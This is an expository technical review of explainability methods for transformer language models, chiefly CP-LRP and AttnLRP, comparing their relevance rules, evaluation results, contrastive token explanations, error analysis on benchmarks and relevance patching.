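Suppose one token attends to two others with scores of 2 and 0, and those tokens have scalar values of 3 and 1. The attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 2.76. If this output is also the logit, LRP has a total relevance of 2.76 to distribute.

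Between the attention layers, feed-forward layers process each token separately. Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a set of numbers and divides by roughly their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

### Where relevance appears and disappears

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, started from gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 in ReLU networks, and looked for the layers where the total relevance changes. It changes at products, for example. If $y = ab$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the gradient with respect to $a$ is 3 and the gradient with respect to $b$ is 2. Multiplying each gradient by its input assigns a relevance of 6 to each factor, 12 in total, although $y$ is only 6.

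Attention also multiplies two quantities, weights and values, but the softmax changes the size of the surplus. Ali and colleagues show that the surplus depends on the covariance between the scores and the vectors being averaged. In the two-token example, the higher score belongs to the higher value, and their covariance under the attention weights is 0.42. Gradient times input assigns 3.60 points instead of 2.76, a surplus of twice the covariance. Some covariance is likely in practice because the layer computes both the scores and the vectors from the same tokens.

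In layer normalisation, relevance disappears. Doubling every input barely changes the output, so the gradient is close to zero in that direction, and gradient times input passes on only the fraction

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{var}(x)}$$

With a variance of 1 and the common setting $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, about one millionth of the relevance gets through.

### CP-LRP holds the attention weights fixed

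Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the awkward quantities as constants during the backward pass. With the attention weights fixed, attention is an ordinary linear layer, and the basic rule applies to the values:

$$R_{v_i} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}\, v_i}{\sum_{i'} A_{ji'}\, v_{i'}}\, R_{O_j}$$

The rule works on each component of the vectors separately. In the example, the values receive 2.64 and 0.12 points, for a total of 2.76. The queries and keys receive nothing. Layer normalisation is also linear once its divisor is treated as a constant, so LRP-0 can pass relevance through it without losing any.

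These rules need very little code because deep learning software can treat chosen quantities as constants when it computes gradients. The user marks the attention weights and the divisors as constants, then runs gradient times input. On short film reviews, this took 0.012 seconds per text, slightly less than unmodified gradient times input.

Ali and colleagues checked conservation by comparing each output with the sum of its relevance map. The two were close under CP-LRP, with small differences that probably came from biases. Under gradient times input, the sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs on a transformer that classified handwritten digits.

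They also ran an insertion test on each change separately, using nine datasets of texts, molecules and digits, and tracked the probability of the correct class. The table shows results for four of the datasets, and higher values are better.

| Method | IMDB (film reviews) | SST-2 (short reviews) | Tweets (emotions) | BACE (molecules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
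| Attention weights fixed | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| Normalisation divisor fixed | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| Both fixed | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.707 |

Most of the improvement comes from fixing the divisor in layer normalisation. Also fixing the attention weights improved the result on all nine datasets, but never by more than 0.015. It helped more when the least relevant parts were removed first, reducing the output error on SST-2 from 1.78 to 1.56. The evidence for CP-LRP's treatment of normalisation is therefore much stronger than the evidence for fixing the attention weights.

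Fixing the weights leaves out one effect of removing a token, which is that the remaining tokens take over its attention. If the network masks the second token in the example, the first gets all the attention and the output rises to 3. For a single attention layer, masking token $i$ lowers the output by

$$\frac{A_i\,(v_i - O)}{1 - A_i}$$

so the effect depends on whether the token's value is above or below the weighted average. The drops are 1.76 for the first token and −0.24 for the second. CP-LRP gives the second token +0.12, which has the wrong sign.

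### AttnLRP also passes relevance through the weights

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that CP-LRP can't explain why the model attended to one token instead of another. Their rule for a product gives half of the relevance to each factor. Applied to attention, and leaving out the small constant that prevents division by zero, it reads

$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}\, V_{ip}}{2\, O_{jp}}\, R_{O_{jp}}, \qquad R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}\, V_{ip}}{2\, O_{jp}}\, R_{O_{jp}}$$

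where $p$ numbers the components of the value vectors. A second rule carries the relevance of the attention weights back through the softmax to the scores:

$$R_{Z_{ji}} = Z_{ji} \left( R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji} \sum_{i'} R_{A_{ji'}} \right)$$

Each score is a product of a query and a key, so the half-and-half rule applies again. Layer normalisation works as in CP-LRP.

In the example, the values receive 1.32 and 0.06 points, and the attention weights receive the same amounts. The softmax rule turns the weights' 1.38 points into 0.21 for the first score and 0 for the second, which reduces the total from 2.76 to 1.59.

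Sources disagree on whether AttnLRP conserves relevance. You, Zeng and colleagues write that its rules conserve relevance locally. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on AttnLRP, state in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the softmax rule does not conserve relevance. A small calculation supports the latter. With scores (2, 0) and relevance (1, 0) on the attention weights, the rule returns about (0.24, 0), so about three quarters of the relevance is lost. With relevance (0, 1) on the weights, it returns about (−1.76, 0), so the total changes sign.

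When all the scores are zero, a softmax still outputs equal weights instead of zeros, which Achtibat and colleagues compare to a bias in the original paper. They acknowledge that this bias technically violates conservation, but they count its relevance as preserved, just as LRP-0 conserves relevance if a network's biases count as inputs. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to include the bias's relevance in the total. The rule for products does conserve relevance, but users shouldn't expect the relevance of the tokens to add up to the logit.

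Achtibat and colleagues accepted the loss for a practical reason. Earlier versions of LRP for transformers forced the softmax to conserve relevance, for instance by spreading the bias's share evenly over the scores. In the example, this would give the second score some relevance even though it is zero, and the next rule would have to divide by that zero. On the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMa 2, such versions produced relevance values of up to $10^{15}$, compared with between −4 and 4 for AttnLRP and CP-LRP.

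The factor $Z_{ji}$ in the softmax rule causes a different problem. Adding the same number to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, so a score of zero has no special meaning. For example, scores of 0 and −2 give the same weights and output as scores of 2 and 0. But for 0 and −2, the rule assigns no relevance to the first score and 0.21 to the second, whose token lowers the output. If a bias in the keys caused the shift, it is harmless because the bias absorbs the difference one step further down. If the tokens themselves caused the shift, it can change their relevance.

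Passing relevance to queries and keys also matters for word order. Attention treats its input as an unordered set, so transformers must encode position separately. BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each token's vector, while Llama models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Ali and colleagues treated the sum of the word and position vectors as the input, so each token's relevance in their check includes that of its position. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls for separate attribution to positions and describes it as the missing ingredient in explaining transformers. CP-LRP can't provide this for Llama's rotations, which act only on queries and keys.

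### The first comparisons

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on language models and image transformers. On LLaMa 2, they removed tokens in order of increasing relevance, then in order of decreasing relevance, and measured the area between the two logit curves. They asked Mixtral 8x7b questions about a passage and counted how often the most relevant token was inside the answer. The table shows the results of replacing CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's, one type of layer at a time.

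| Layers using AttnLRP | LLaMa 2, IMDB | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CP-LRP throughout) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| Attention and gated feed-forward | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| These and routing | – | – | 0.96 |

AttnLRP clearly beat CP-LRP, but only about half of the gain came from attention. Ali and colleagues had not discussed gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, or routing layers, which use a softmax to weight the contributions of several subnetworks. Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to both by holding the gates fixed, so they built part of the baseline that AttnLRP beat. On Flan-T5-XL, which has neither kind of layer, accuracy rose only from 0.90 to 0.94.

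The Mixtral test also measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since a model can use words outside the answer to find it. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this and use the test only to identify a trend.

For image transformers, the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP mattered much less than the rule used in the linear and convolutional layers outside attention. On ViT-B-16, CP-LRP with the epsilon rule scored 2.53 on the removal test. Switching those layers to the gamma rule raised the score to 6.06, and AttnLRP with the same gamma rule reached 6.19. The gamma values came from a search over many settings and may not suit other models.

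AttnLRP also assigns relevance to every unit inside the network. The small language model Phi-1.5 continued the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified a feed-forward unit that responds to text about cold. When Achtibat and colleagues switched this unit off and strongly amplified another linked to sweets, the model placed the bear in a candy store. This shows that the units can affect the output, but amplifying a unit far beyond its normal activity is a weak test of how much it contributed to "Arctic". The newer method *Layer-wise Target Propagation* is designed specifically to score a model's internal components efficiently.

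### Maps that depend on how the code groups a product

It seems reasonable to expect the same relevance map from two networks that compute the same function, a requirement called implementation invariance. LRP was already known to violate it in some networks with ReLUs or batch normalisation, and You et al. proved that AttnLRP's rule for products violates it too.

A program can compute $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ by multiplying 2 by 3 first and then multiplying the result by 4. If the backward pass starts with 24 points of relevance and splits them equally between the two factors at each multiplication, the 4 receives 12 points, and the 2 and 3 receive 6 each. If the program multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 receives 12 points, and the 3 and 4 receive 6 each.

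| Calculation | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2 \times 3) \times 4$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $2 \times (3 \times 4)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Setting any factor to zero removes all 24 points, so each factor has a leave-one-out score of 24. These scores add up to 72, so no map that conserves relevance can match their size, but a map of (8, 8, 8) would match their proportions. AttnLRP gives this map if the program treats the whole product as one operation, because the rule in the original paper divides relevance equally among any number of factors.

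You et al. then looked for the problem in trained networks. Without the softmax, attention is a product of three matrices, and a program can compute it as $(QK^\top)V$ or as $Q(K^\top V)$. They built both versions with the same weights and trained them to 85 percent accuracy at recognising handwritten digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. The AttnLRP maps of the two versions had an average correlation of only 0.79, although the networks gave the same answer for every image.

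Neither map agreed with the leave-one-out scores (correlations of 0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both versions, as its definition guarantees, but these correlated with leave-one-out at −0.37, so invariance doesn't make a map faithful. The −0.37 is hard to interpret, though, because You and colleagues divided each map by its sum before computing correlations, and dividing by a negative sum reverses the sign.

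It is less clear how much this matters in ordinary transformers, where the softmax sits between the two products and prevents a program from regrouping them. You and colleagues say only that standard attention may have the same problem. One common regrouping, applying the layer's output weights before averaging the values instead of after, is harmless because the attention weights and the values still receive half of the relevance each.

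The relevance assigned in gated layers depends more on how the program groups its operations. In LLaMa 2, a gated layer computes $u\,\sigma(u)\,w$, where $\sigma$ is a fixed function and $u$ and $w$ both depend on the input. If $u\,\sigma(u)$ counts as one operation, $w$ receives half of the relevance. If the program multiplies $\sigma(u)$ by $w$ first, $w$ receives a quarter.

Software that applies LRP automatically has to deal with this. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which works backward through the graph of operations recorded during the forward pass and handles each operation once all the relevance from above has arrived. When it has to postpone a step, it uses a placeholder called a Promise to record the operations it will need later. DynamicLRP is meant to explain any model without new code for its architecture. But because it follows the recorded operations,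 its results can depend on how the programmer grouped them, unless its rules treat the whole product as one unit.

You et al. suggest treating larger blocks of attention as one unit, but they don't develop or test a rule for doing so. The idea is similar to merging batch normalisation into the preceding layer, which makes z-plus maps independent of how the programmer wrote the layer.

### Leave-one-out and removal tests rank the methods differently

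You et al. also compared the two methods on BERT models trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. They computed leave-one-out scores for the predicted class's logit by masking one token at a time. They also ran a removal test in both directions and measured the gap between the results, which should be large. The comparison included attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the value vectors.

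| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, removal gap | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On the short reviews of SST, CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP had a slightly larger removal gap. AttnLRP was better at finding the tokens that mattered most, since the output fell further when its most relevant tokens were removed first. However, the output held up better when CP-LRP's least relevant tokens were removed first, so CP-LRP was better at finding tokens that didn't matter.

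On IMDB's longer reviews, CP-LRP and AttnLRP had almost the same correlation, and CP-LRP had the larger gap. The paper's general claim that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on removal tests therefore holds only for SST.

The low gaps for leave-one-out itself help explain the disagreement. If a long review states its verdict several times, masking one token may barely change the logit because the other statements remain. A removal test takes away many tokens in turn, so a map that marks all the repetitions scores well. The units also differed on IMDB, where You and colleagues removed blocks of 16 tokens in the removal test but masked single tokens for leave-one-out. A map can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other without being wrong about the network.

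You et al. replaced AttnLRP with CP-LRP in some of BERT's 12 layers to find out where the two methods diverge.

| Layers using CP-LRP | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 6.39 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 6.41 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
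| 2 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

They conclude that fixing the attention weights helps most in the middle and later layers. The SST results are consistent with this, since changing only layers 7 to 12 gave a higher correlation than changing all of them. On IMDB, changing the last two layers lowered the correlation but increased the removal gap, so the two measures give conflicting results for those layers.

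The gap on SST also changes erratically. Adding layer 1 to the other eleven lowered it from 0.98 to 0.79, while changing layer 1 alone raised it from 0.83 to 0.87. The difference of 0.04 between the two methods on SST is therefore too small to rank them.

You et al. blame the softmax rule for AttnLRP's lower correlation. They argue that the rule relies on the local slope of the softmax, which can be small even when removing a token would have a large effect. They also argue that equal scores lead LRP to spread relevance evenly over tokens that contribute nothing. However, if all the scores are zero, the rule gives each score zero relevance. A better explanation may be that the scores' zero point is arbitrary.

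The experiment can't settle this, because switching to CP-LRP removes both the softmax rule and the half-and-half split. You et al. list further limitations: they tested only BERT and a simple attention network, masking tokens may produce inputs unlike those in training, and they offer no remedy for the faults they found.

### Results change with the model

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on more models, using a task in which a model chooses between the singular and plural form of a verb. They used each method to explain the logit difference between the two forms and checked how highly it ranked the verb's subject, as identified by a grammar parser. A sentence scores 1 if a token of the subject ranks first, one half if it ranks second, one third if it ranks third, and so on. The scores are averaged over the sentences that the model got right. In the table, CP-LRP is the method they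 call LRP.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| CP-LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient times input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
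| Random | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit also holds the attention weights fixed but doesn't trace relevance back through the feed-forward layers. It did best on GPT-2, followed by CP-LRP, while AttnLRP led by a wide margin on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the order changes between model families. Gated layers may partly explain the Llama result, since much of AttnLRP's advantage on Llama 2 came from them. But the order of AttnLRP and CP-LRP also reverses between BERT and GPT-2, neither of which has gates.

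Gradient times input performed close to random on GPT-2 and Llama, as one would expect if normalisation layers destroy most of its relevance. The LRP methods did far better, so at least some of their corrections help.

The answer key assumes that a model uses the subject to choose the verb form. A model could also use another word that agrees with the subject, and a faithful map would then lose points. The key can also contain errors. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on that benchmark with GPT-2 small, while Arras and colleagues found 0.81.

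Arras and colleagues also showed that AttnLRP, like CP-LRP, needs only a modified version of gradient times input. To halve the relevance at a product $ab$, the program replaces it with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}ab + \left[\tfrac{1}{2}ab\right]_{\text{constant}}$$

The output is the same, but the gradient is half as large, so each factor receives half the relevance. This made AttnLRP nearly twice as fast as the original software on BERT-base, and about 1.6 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B. Trying both methods on a new model therefore takes little time, which is useful as long as no one can predict which method will suit the model.

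## Why a language model chose one token rather than another

A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and most of the preceding text supports many of them at once. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that this makes ordinary relevance maps less useful for language models than for classifiers with a few classes. In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input typically gives the most relevance to the last word, "from", which explains why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next but supports "crying" and "walking" just as well. When they asked why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", the main evidence was "dog", and when the alternative was "walking", it was "stop".

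Yin and Neubig applied three existing methods, none of them LRP, to the difference between two tokens' outputs instead of to one token's output. The methods were the size of the gradient, gradient times input, and erasing one token at a time.

They first tested these maps on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". They used grammar rules to identify the word that determines which sentence is correct, here "teenagers". On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive maps generally ranked this word higher than ordinary maps did, and ordinary maps did not always beat random scores. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the predicted one. Because the expected answers come from grammar, the test measures how plausible the maps are to people. The test also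 favors contrastive maps, because an ordinary map for "themselves" must also account for why a pronoun comes next.

In a second test, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two tokens GPT-2 had favoured. Random guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The table shows, in percent, their accuracy and how often they called the explanation useful.

| Explanation shown | All sentences | Model right | Model wrong | Called useful |
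|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Erasure | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

Contrastive maps raised the students' accuracy in guessing the model's choice by about 1.5 points, which Yin and Neubig report as significant. When the model was wrong, the students still did little better than chance. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, more accurate guesses would not show that a map is faithful to the model.

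### Passing back the difference between two tokens

Contrasting two tokens takes no more computation than explaining one. A language model computes each token's logit by multiplying the final hidden vector $h$, component by component, by an output vector that belongs to that token, and adding up the products. The logit difference between a target token $t$ and a contrast token $c$ is therefore

$$y_t - y_c = h \cdot (w_t - w_c)$$

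An invented example with three components shows what the subtraction removes. Real components rarely have such clear meanings.

| Component of $h$ | Barking | Crying | Walking | Barking minus crying | Barking minus walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verb in "-ing" | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Something unwanted | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum (the logit) | 9 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

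The first component contributes most of each logit, so it would dominate an ordinary relevance map, but it cancels out in both comparisons. LRP starts from the values in one of the last two columns and propagates them back to the input in a single backward pass.

With z-plus, subtracting the output vectors first can give a different map from subtracting two finished maps. The two approaches give the same map when AttnLRP or CP-LRP runs as modified gradient times input, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients.

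### Explaining errors on benchmarks

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study why language models make mistakes. They applied AttnLRP to errors by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and by training checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think. The target token is the first wrong token in the model's answer, and the contrast token is one that would have corrected the answer. Positive relevance therefore indicates support for the wrong token, and negative relevance indicates support for the correction.

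The first wrong token is hard to locate exactly. Four large language models each proposed one, and people checked the cases where at least two of the four agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, two or more models agreed to within three tokens in 87 to 89 percent of cases, but exact agreement was only 56 to 74 percent. The exact position matters because a logit difference applies to a single position, and the choice between tokens is different at the position next to it.

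For the contrast token, Tan and colleagues took the highest-ranked of the model's ten most probable tokens that would repair the answer. If none would, they searched a stronger model's top ten, and if that failed too, they chose a token by hand. They state that the contrast token must actually restore a correct answer, but their detailed procedure requires only that it would plausibly lead to a more correct continuation. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the contrast token's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable. This threshold is above the logit differences of up to about 0.5 that rounding can cause.

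Most errors did not pass these filters.

| Benchmark | Task | Average input (tokens) | Errors collected | Usable pairs | Errors without a contrast token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 54 | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | Acting through software tools | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 116 | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 169 | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

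On EvalPlus, Tan and colleagues excluded another 43.3 percent of errors because they could not identify a single token as the first mistake. The remaining cases are therefore mostly errors that changing one token can repair. They are less likely to include plans that were wrong from the start or mistakes that built up over several steps. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes that build up over several steps require comparing whole phrases or steps.

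The number of cases is also unclear. The percentages imply about 145 usable cases across IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, but the appendix on internal structure describes "all 57 clean failure traces" from these benchmarks.

### Reading the maps

Two people sorted the usable cases into three groups: errors the input map made understandable, errors only a map of the model's internal states made understandable, and errors neither map helped with. The input map was enough in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, and in 34 of the 57 cases in the appendix. Only about 19 percent of the errors on those three benchmarks were usable, so at the appendix's rate, input maps would explain roughly one error in nine.

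In the paper's best-known case, an IFEval prompt asks for a Shakespearean travel plan for Japan without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, and the contrast token is "and". The word "commas" has clearly negative relevance in the map for Qwen3-4B but none in the map for Qwen3-0.6B, so the instruction does not count against the comma in the smaller model. Tan and colleagues call the smaller model's pattern underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

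The label may not fit this case, because the word "commas" may have had the wrong effect on the model rather than too little weight. Tan and colleagues compare attribution methods on the same sentence and report that AttnLRP gives the word high importance. If both descriptions concern the same model, the word's relevance must have been positive, so mentioning commas would have made a comma more likely.

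The second pattern is overweighting an irrelevant token. A coding prompt begins with a function that takes two numbers, `a` and `b`, in either order. Qwen3-0.6B starts its loop at `a`, but it should start at the smaller of the two. The map gives high relevance to the `(a` in the function's first line. Tan and colleagues call this token irrelevant, but a programmer might well disagree, because that line defines the variable the model used.

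Both labels depend on a judgement of how much relevance a word should have. They are also easy to apply. The wrong token had the higher logit in every case, so positive relevance has to outweigh negative relevance, apart from the relevance that AttnLRP loses or assigns to special tokens such as the start-of-text marker. Someone looking for too little relevance against the error, or too much in its favour, will therefore usually find one or the other.

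Agreement between the two annotators was low at first. They put 71 percent of IFEval cases, 50 percent of MATH cases and 47 percent of EvalPlus cases in the same group. After they discussed the definitions, agreement reached 88 percent on the groups and 83 percent on the error patterns, both measured only on EvalPlus.

Neither kind of map explained many of the MATH cases. In the first round of labelling, only 5 of 16 MATH cases were clear enough to assign an error pattern, compared with 18 of 21 on IFEval. In one case, the model was giving a value for $(1.0175)^{20}$ and wrote 1.4 followed by the digit 0 instead of 1. A map of the input can mark the numbers the model used, but not the step at which the multiplication went wrong. Tan and colleagues expect that explaining such errors will require tracing individual units.

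### Following relevance between layers

When the input map was not enough, Tan and colleagues built an attribution graph. Its nodes are the model's hidden vectors, one for each token in each layer, and its edges show how much relevance passes from one vector to another. An ordinary backward pass gives the relevance of each node but not the edges. To find these, they take the vector $h_t^{(j)}$ of token $j$ in an upper layer and multiply it by its stored gradient $g_t^{(j)}$, which they hold fixed. They then pass this product down to a lower layer $s$:

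$$A_{ji} = \sum_k h_{s,k}^{(i)}\, \frac{\partial\, (h_t^{(j)} \cdot g_t^{(j)})}{\partial h_{s,k}^{(i)}}$$

$A_{ji}$ is the relevance that token $j$ passes to token $i$. Computing these values separately for each token would be slow, so several tokens are processed as one batch. With 252 tokens and Qwen3-0.6B, batches of 16 cut the time from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds. The gain shrinks with longer inputs.

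In one example, the prompt asks the model to repeat a request and then suggest names in double angular brackets. Qwen3-0.6B had already repeated the request, so it should have opened the brackets, but it wrote "First", with a logit difference of 5.25. The input map showed strong relevance for both options. In the graph, relevance for the brackets doubled at layer 16, from 6.72 to 14.0, and briefly exceeded that for "First". Contributions from the earlier word "First" in layers 18, 20 and 23 then put "First" back ahead. The graph gives more detail than a heatmap, but it describes the flow of relevance, and no experiment on those layers confirms that they decided the outcome.

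Tan and colleagues also looked for types of error in the graphs of 23 cases that the input maps had not explained, but could not group them cleanly. They recommend intervening in the last six to eight of the model's 28 layers, where the largest changes usually occurred. However, LRP starts with all the relevance on the last token's final vector, so large transfers in the last layers may partly reflect where the calculation starts.

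### Masking the most relevant tokens

The most direct evidence that these maps reflect the model comes from a removal test on 60 randomly chosen errors. Tan and colleagues masked input tokens in order of relevance until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Method | Tokens masked on average | Wrong token displaced |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
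| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The LRP methods needed about half as many tokens as the gradient and differed little from each other. The error evidently depends on tokens that the maps highlight.

Tan and colleagues call the last column the fix rate, but the test counts any change away from the wrong token, even if the new choice is also wrong. Masking two words of a 54-token prompt could change the model's answer for many reasons. The comparison doesn't include masking in random order, which would show how often this happens. It also lacks an ordinary AttnLRP map of the wrong token's logit, so it supports using LRP but doesn't show that the contrast helped. A test of the contrast would record the logit difference after each removal and check whether the contrast token ranked first.

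The comparison also includes two measures of how concentrated the relevance is, on which AttnLRP did slightly better. These measures are weak evidence of faithfulness, since a map can concentrate relevance in the wrong places.

### Larger models and later checkpoints

Tan and colleagues next tested the 1.7B and 4B models on the errors Qwen3-0.6B made on IFEval, keeping the same pairs of tokens. The logit differences were mostly lower in the larger models, and most became negative, meaning the contrast token had the higher logit. The relevance of the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far also became more negative. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons, by paying more attention to the task.

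The relevance may largely duplicate the logit differences, though. If a map roughly adds up to the logit difference, its total must turn negative when the model changes its choice. Before comparing models, Tan and colleagues divide each map by its largest absolute value, leaving out special tokens. This removes differences in scale but not in sign. Suppose the small model's map gives 4 points to the answer so far and −1 to the instruction, for a total of 3. Dividing by 4 gives 1 and −0.25, for a total of 0.75. If the larger model's map has 1 and −4, the total is −3 before division and −0.75 after.

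The reported results fit this reading. All three parts of the text had negative relevance in the cases that the larger models corrected, while relevance was nearly the same for every model size in the cases they did not correct. AttnLRP does not conserve relevance exactly, and special tokens can hold a lot of it, so the match is not guaranteed in every case. But a lower total alone is not independent evidence of why a model improved.

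How the relevance is distributed could still be informative. The instruction had zero or positive relevance in the smallest model and clearly negative relevance in the larger ones, as one would expect if the larger models used it better. But the other two parts moved in the same direction, so it is hard to tell how much of the change is specific to the instruction. One could check by deleting the words about commas and measuring how much the logit difference changes in each model.

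The choice of cases also contributes to the trend. In every case, the smallest model favoured the wrong token by more than 1 point, so almost any other model, even one of the same size, would probably favour it less.

Both concerns also apply to the Olmo-3 experiment, which tracks errors from an early checkpoint through about eleven later stages of training. The logit differences fell steadily, and Tan and colleagues note that the largest drops in relevance came at the stages where the logit difference dropped. They present this match as support for using relevance to monitor training, but the logit difference takes much less compute and would have shown the same turning points.

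### From input tokens to internal components

A logit difference can also show which parts of a model produced a choice. The standard causal method, activation patching, runs the model on two prompts, replaces one component's activation in the first run with its value from the second, and records the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates the same effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient, which requires only two forward passes and one backward pass.

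Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient in this estimate with a coefficient from LRP. If LRP gives a component with activation $a$ the relevance $R = a\rho$, then $\rho$ is its relevance per unit of activation. The estimated effect of patching is

$$\hat c = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \rho$$

averaged over many pairs of prompts. If an activation falls from 5 to 2 and $\rho$ is 0.4, relevance patching (RelP) predicts that the logit difference will fall by 1.2. The method involves two contrasts, one between tokens at the output and one between prompts at the input.

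The main experiment used 100 pairs of prompts such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", which the model should complete with A's name. The second prompt of each pair swaps the two names. The table shows how well each estimate correlated with actual activation patching for three kinds of component. The residual stream is the running sum to which every layer adds its output. AtP stands for attribution patching.

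| Model | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | Feed-forward, AtP | Feed-forward, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
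| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

RelP did better in every comparison except attention in GPT-2 small, and the same was true of the two other models tested. This is stronger evidence than most removal tests provide, because the estimates have to match the sizes of measured effects, up to scale, and those effects are changes in the same logit difference that LRP explains. The weak results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, leave some doubt about how well RelP works at that size.

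Jafari and colleagues used LRP-0 for linear layers and held the normalisation divisors fixed, but applied no special rule to attention. Their results therefore support LRP's treatment of normalisation and activation functions, but do not show whether CP-LRP or AttnLRP is better.

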